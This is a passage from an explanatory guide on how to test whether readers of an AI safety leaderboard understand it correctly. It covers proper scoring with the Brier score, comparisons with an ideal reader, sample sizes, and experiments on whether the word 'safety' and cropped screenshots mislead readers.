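In the closest precedent, Jung and colleagues asked ten people to think aloud while choosing a model with an interactive ranking. One participant said that reading sample prompts "helped me select a model with more confidence". But a bad display can raise confidence too. In Correll and Gleicher's election experiment, people felt more confident without the error bar, although they followed the poll less closely. Asking readers whether a leaderboard seems clear therefore won't show whether they understood it.

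### Writing down the right answers

Before anyone sees the display, the maker should write down some questions and the answers that the data support. For the three-model example, the list might look like this:

| Question | Answer the data support |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that A's true average is higher than B's? | 61% |
| How likely is it that A has the highest true average of the three? | About 51% |
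| How likely is it that B keeps to permitted actions better than A? | Over 99% |
| How likely are A's safeguards to hold against a skilled attacker? | The test doesn't show this |

The 61% is calculated from A's half-point lead and the standard error of that lead, assuming no earlier reason to favour either model. The test should therefore use invented names, because a reader who recognises a trusted developer might answer 80% without misreading anything. It should also let readers answer "the leaderboard doesn't show this". If most of them give a number for the last question instead, they are drawing conclusions about something the group never tested.

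A reader may give a wrong answer because the display left out information they needed. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, reviewed 46 experiments on decisions people made with AI help. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information to work out the right decision. Similarly, someone who sees only "1. Model A, 2. Model B" can't work out that the right answer is 61%. If they answer 95%, the ranked list needs fixing, and the test hasn't measured how well they read charts.

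### Scoring a probability

The maker assigns participants to displays at random. If people could choose between a table and an animation, those who chose the animation might know more statistics, and their answers would differ for that reason.

Each participant then gives a probability as a percentage, and the maker scores it with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the answer and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if A is truly ahead and 0 if it isn't. Nobody knows the true averages of real models, but for invented ones a computer can draw them at random from the values that the data make plausible, which puts A ahead in 61% of draws. A reader who answers q can then expect a score of:

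0.61 × (1 − q)² + 0.39 × q²

| Answer | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 61%, the supported answer | 0.238 |
| 50%, from someone who has seen nothing | 0.250 |
| 95%, from someone whom the ranked list has convinced | 0.354 |

The convinced reader scores worse than someone who never saw the leaderboard. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means people get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Participants should know the rule in advance so that they all have the same goal.

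The maker should score every answer separately before averaging. If half the readers said 95% and the other half 27%, their average answer would be exactly 61%, but each of them would have an expected score of 0.354. The expected score is also a better measure than the result of a single draw. As Hullman and colleagues point out, taking an umbrella because rain was forecast isn't a mistake just because the day turns out dry.

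Participants should make a decision as well as say which systems are good, because people with good information can still choose badly. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants could make predictions themselves or delegate them to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing only the systems' accuracy improved people's choices, though less so when poor systems were common. When the display also showed the quality of each system's data, participants avoided the poor systems. But they delegated only about 58% of the predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than if they had always delegated.

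### Comparing readers with an ideal reader

Readers can score low on a test because the display lacks the information they need or because they don't use it. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates these causes by calculating how well an ideal reader would do with the same display.

In their example, a manager must decide each night whether to salt a car park. Salting on a night that stays above freezing loses 10 points, and not salting on a night that freezes loses 100. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. An ideal reader who sees the uncertainty salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.69 points on average. A reader who sees only the 5°C forecast can't tell the nights apart and does best by never salting, which loses 7.96 on average. The difference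 of 2.27 points is the value of the information that the plainer display leaves out.

A leaderboard's maker can set up a similar decision. Suppose participants see three boards on which the top model leads the second by 0.5, 1.5 or 3 points, with the same margin of error each time. The probabilities that the top model is truly safer, given the data, are 61%, 81% and 96%. Participants imagine that their company uses the second model and decide whether to switch to the top one. They gain 1 point if the top model is truly safer and lose 3 if it isn't, so switching makes sense only when the probability is above 75%.

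An ideal reader stays put on the first board, switches on the other two, and earns 0.36 points per board on average. Someone who switches every time without looking earns 0.17. The table uses invented answers to show three ways real readers might also earn only 0.17.

| Display | Readers' answers for the three boards | Points earned | Points after recalibration | Most the display allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
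| Ranks only | 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Scores with intervals | 95%, 95%, 95% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Simulated orders | 80%, 90%, 97% | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

To recalibrate the answers, the maker groups the boards by the answer readers gave, checks how often the leader was truly ahead in each group, and makes the best decision for that frequency. Readers of the simulated orders gave a different answer for each board, so they had noticed that some leads were more secure than others, but the numbers they gave were too high. Printing the probability beside the animation might be enough to help them.

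Readers of the intervals had the same information but answered as if all three boards were alike. They need a display that makes the difference easier to see, such as the lead printed next to its margin of error. More explanation would not help readers of the ranks, because the three ranked lists are identical and don't show which lead is reliable.

All three groups made identical decisions, so the maker needs the probabilities to tell them apart. The maker also needs several boards because, as Wu and colleagues note, the method fails if everyone sees the same data. An ideal reader would then gain nothing by looking at the board.

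The researchers applied their method to two award-winning experiments. In one, people used charts of bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. The original study reported that about 80% of decisions made with one of the best displays earned more than 90% of the best possible result. This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who ignored the charts and always left at the same time would have averaged between 90% and 96% of the best result, depending on the scenario.

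In the other experiment, participants decided whether to hire a player for a fantasy sports team. Their decisions were fairly close to ideal, but the probabilities they gave looked much worse until Wu and colleagues recalibrated them, possibly because participants estimated how likely the team was to score more with the player than without, whereas the reward depended on the chance of winning. A leaderboard test should have readers estimate the probability their decision depends on.

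The maker should also check that the rewards give participants a reason to look at the boards. If participants received a dollar minus their Brier score for each board, someone who always answered 79%, the average for the three boards, would expect to earn only two cents less per board than the ideal reader. The switching decision gives participants a better reason to look, since those who ignore the boards lose about half the reward.

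### How many readers to recruit

The formula for the number of test prompts also gives the number of readers needed per display, if the variance of readers' answers replaces that of models' responses. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 10-point shift in the average answer with 80% power and the usual 5% false-alarm rate takes 98 readers per display. Detecting a 5-point shift takes 392.

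The standard deviation of 25 points is an assumption, but a reasonably cautious one. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI recommendations, reports that 377 participants' beliefs about an AI's accuracy had a standard deviation of 20.6 points. With that figure, 67 readers per display would be enough. Beliefs about which of two models is safer might vary more, so a small pilot is worthwhile.

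Comparing four displays with each other takes six comparisons, and correcting for the added risk of a false alarm raises the number of readers needed to about 150 per display. The maker should then test the winner again on new people, because the top score among several displays is partly due to luck, as it is among several model versions. With 98 readers each, the best of four equally good displays would look about 2.6 points better than it really is.

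### Testing the word "safety"

The same method can test a title. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) showed people identical scores under different labels. Participants judged whether an AI model had correctly answered a question about an image they couldn't see. They read the question, the model's answer and its explanation, and most groups also saw a score for the explanation's quality. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each group. Each person judged ten answers, gaining 10 cents for a correct judgement and losing 10 cents for a wrong one.

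| What participants saw | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Score labelled as confidence that the explanation is correct | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| Same score, labelled as confidence that it describes the image accurately | 67.5% | 44.4% | 16.0% |
| Same score, labelled as confidence that it rules out the other choices | 68.5% | 44.7% | 13.3% |

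The first column leaves out people who said they were unsure. He and colleagues concluded that participants responded to the numbers and not to the labels. The scores clearly helped, but the evidence about labels is weaker. The 2.7-point gap between the first two labels has a 95% interval from about −5 to +10 points, and the true interval is probably wider because each person gave ten related answers. A fairly large effect is therefore still possible. Participants also rejected nearly twice as many right answers under the second label as under the first, a borderline result that justifies repeating the test with more people.

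All three labels also described an AI's confidence in an explanation. "Safety" is a much broader word, and it may lead readers to draw conclusions about behaviour that nobody tested. The group could test this by presenting only the refusal results (C 99, A 96, B 84) under the titles "Safety Leaderboard", "Refusal Leaderboard" and "Model Test Results", with the same scores and one-sentence description of the test each time. Readers would then estimate the chance that A refuses harmful requests more often than B, and the chance that A keeps to permitted actions better than B.

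The board contains no results about permitted actions, on which A did far worse. The question about those actions has no single right answer for readers, since a model that behaves well in one way often behaves well in another. But random assignment gives the three groups similar background knowledge, and the title adds no facts about the models. If readers' answers averaged 60% under "Refusal Leaderboard" and 75% under "Safety Leaderboard", the maker could attribute the 15-point difference to the word "Safety", after allowing for chance.

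The group could also ask readers how far testing can eliminate an AI system's flaws, protect it from hackers or prevent harmful use, using survey questions from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). The answers would show whether the word "safety" also makes people expect more of testing in general.

There is evidence that safety-related labels affect how people see AI products. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Almeida, Glaum and Scott, 2026) concludes that certification labels increase adoption by increasing trust. For *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels rating their trustworthiness. Higher ratings increased people's trust in the products, their willingness to use them and the price they thought the products were worth. Because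 the products didn't exist, the experiment can't show whether that trust was justified.

Participants in Pfeuffer's study judged unlabelled products about as favourably as those with a middle rating. Readers of a leaderboard might likewise assume that an untested model is average. The maker can check this by showing some readers a Model D marked "not tested", leaving it out for others, and asking both groups how D compares with B.

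### Editors, ministers and screenshots

These tests are affordable. He and colleagues paid participants in their main study $1,561, or roughly $3 each, so comparing two displays with 98 readers per display would cost about $600.

Ministers and newspaper editors may respond to a display differently from paid participants. The study by He and colleagues recruited Americans with university degrees, paid them for accuracy, and made them wait long enough to read each explanation before answering. Someone glancing at a leaderboard between meetings has no enforced wait or bonus, and would probably take in less. An official may also have staff who read the notes, or a policy that the ranking seems to support.

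The maker can rarely recruit enough officials for an experiment. With ten editors per display, the maker could reliably detect only shifts of about 31 points or more. Interviews are a better use of the editors' time. The maker can ask each editor to explain what the leaderboard shows, then send them a written summary to correct, as Sadeghi and colleagues did after interviewing researchers. The interviews can reveal misreadings to look for in the larger test, though not how common they are.

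Many readers will see only a screenshot of the top few rows, without the notes, the hover text or the column that didn't fit. The maker should crop the page as a hurried user would and test the image as a separate display. If readers of the full page are on average 65% confident that A's lead over B is real, and readers of the screenshot are 85% confident, the missing information belongs inside the table. A line under the top row giving the lead and its margin of error is harder to crop out than a note at the bottom.

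The maker can also test how people might describe the leaderboard to others, by asking some participants to write a headline about it, then showing the headlines to new readers and asking them the same questions. If many of the headlines call Model A "the safest AI", the maker can still change the title or put a more accurate sentence at the top for journalists to copy.
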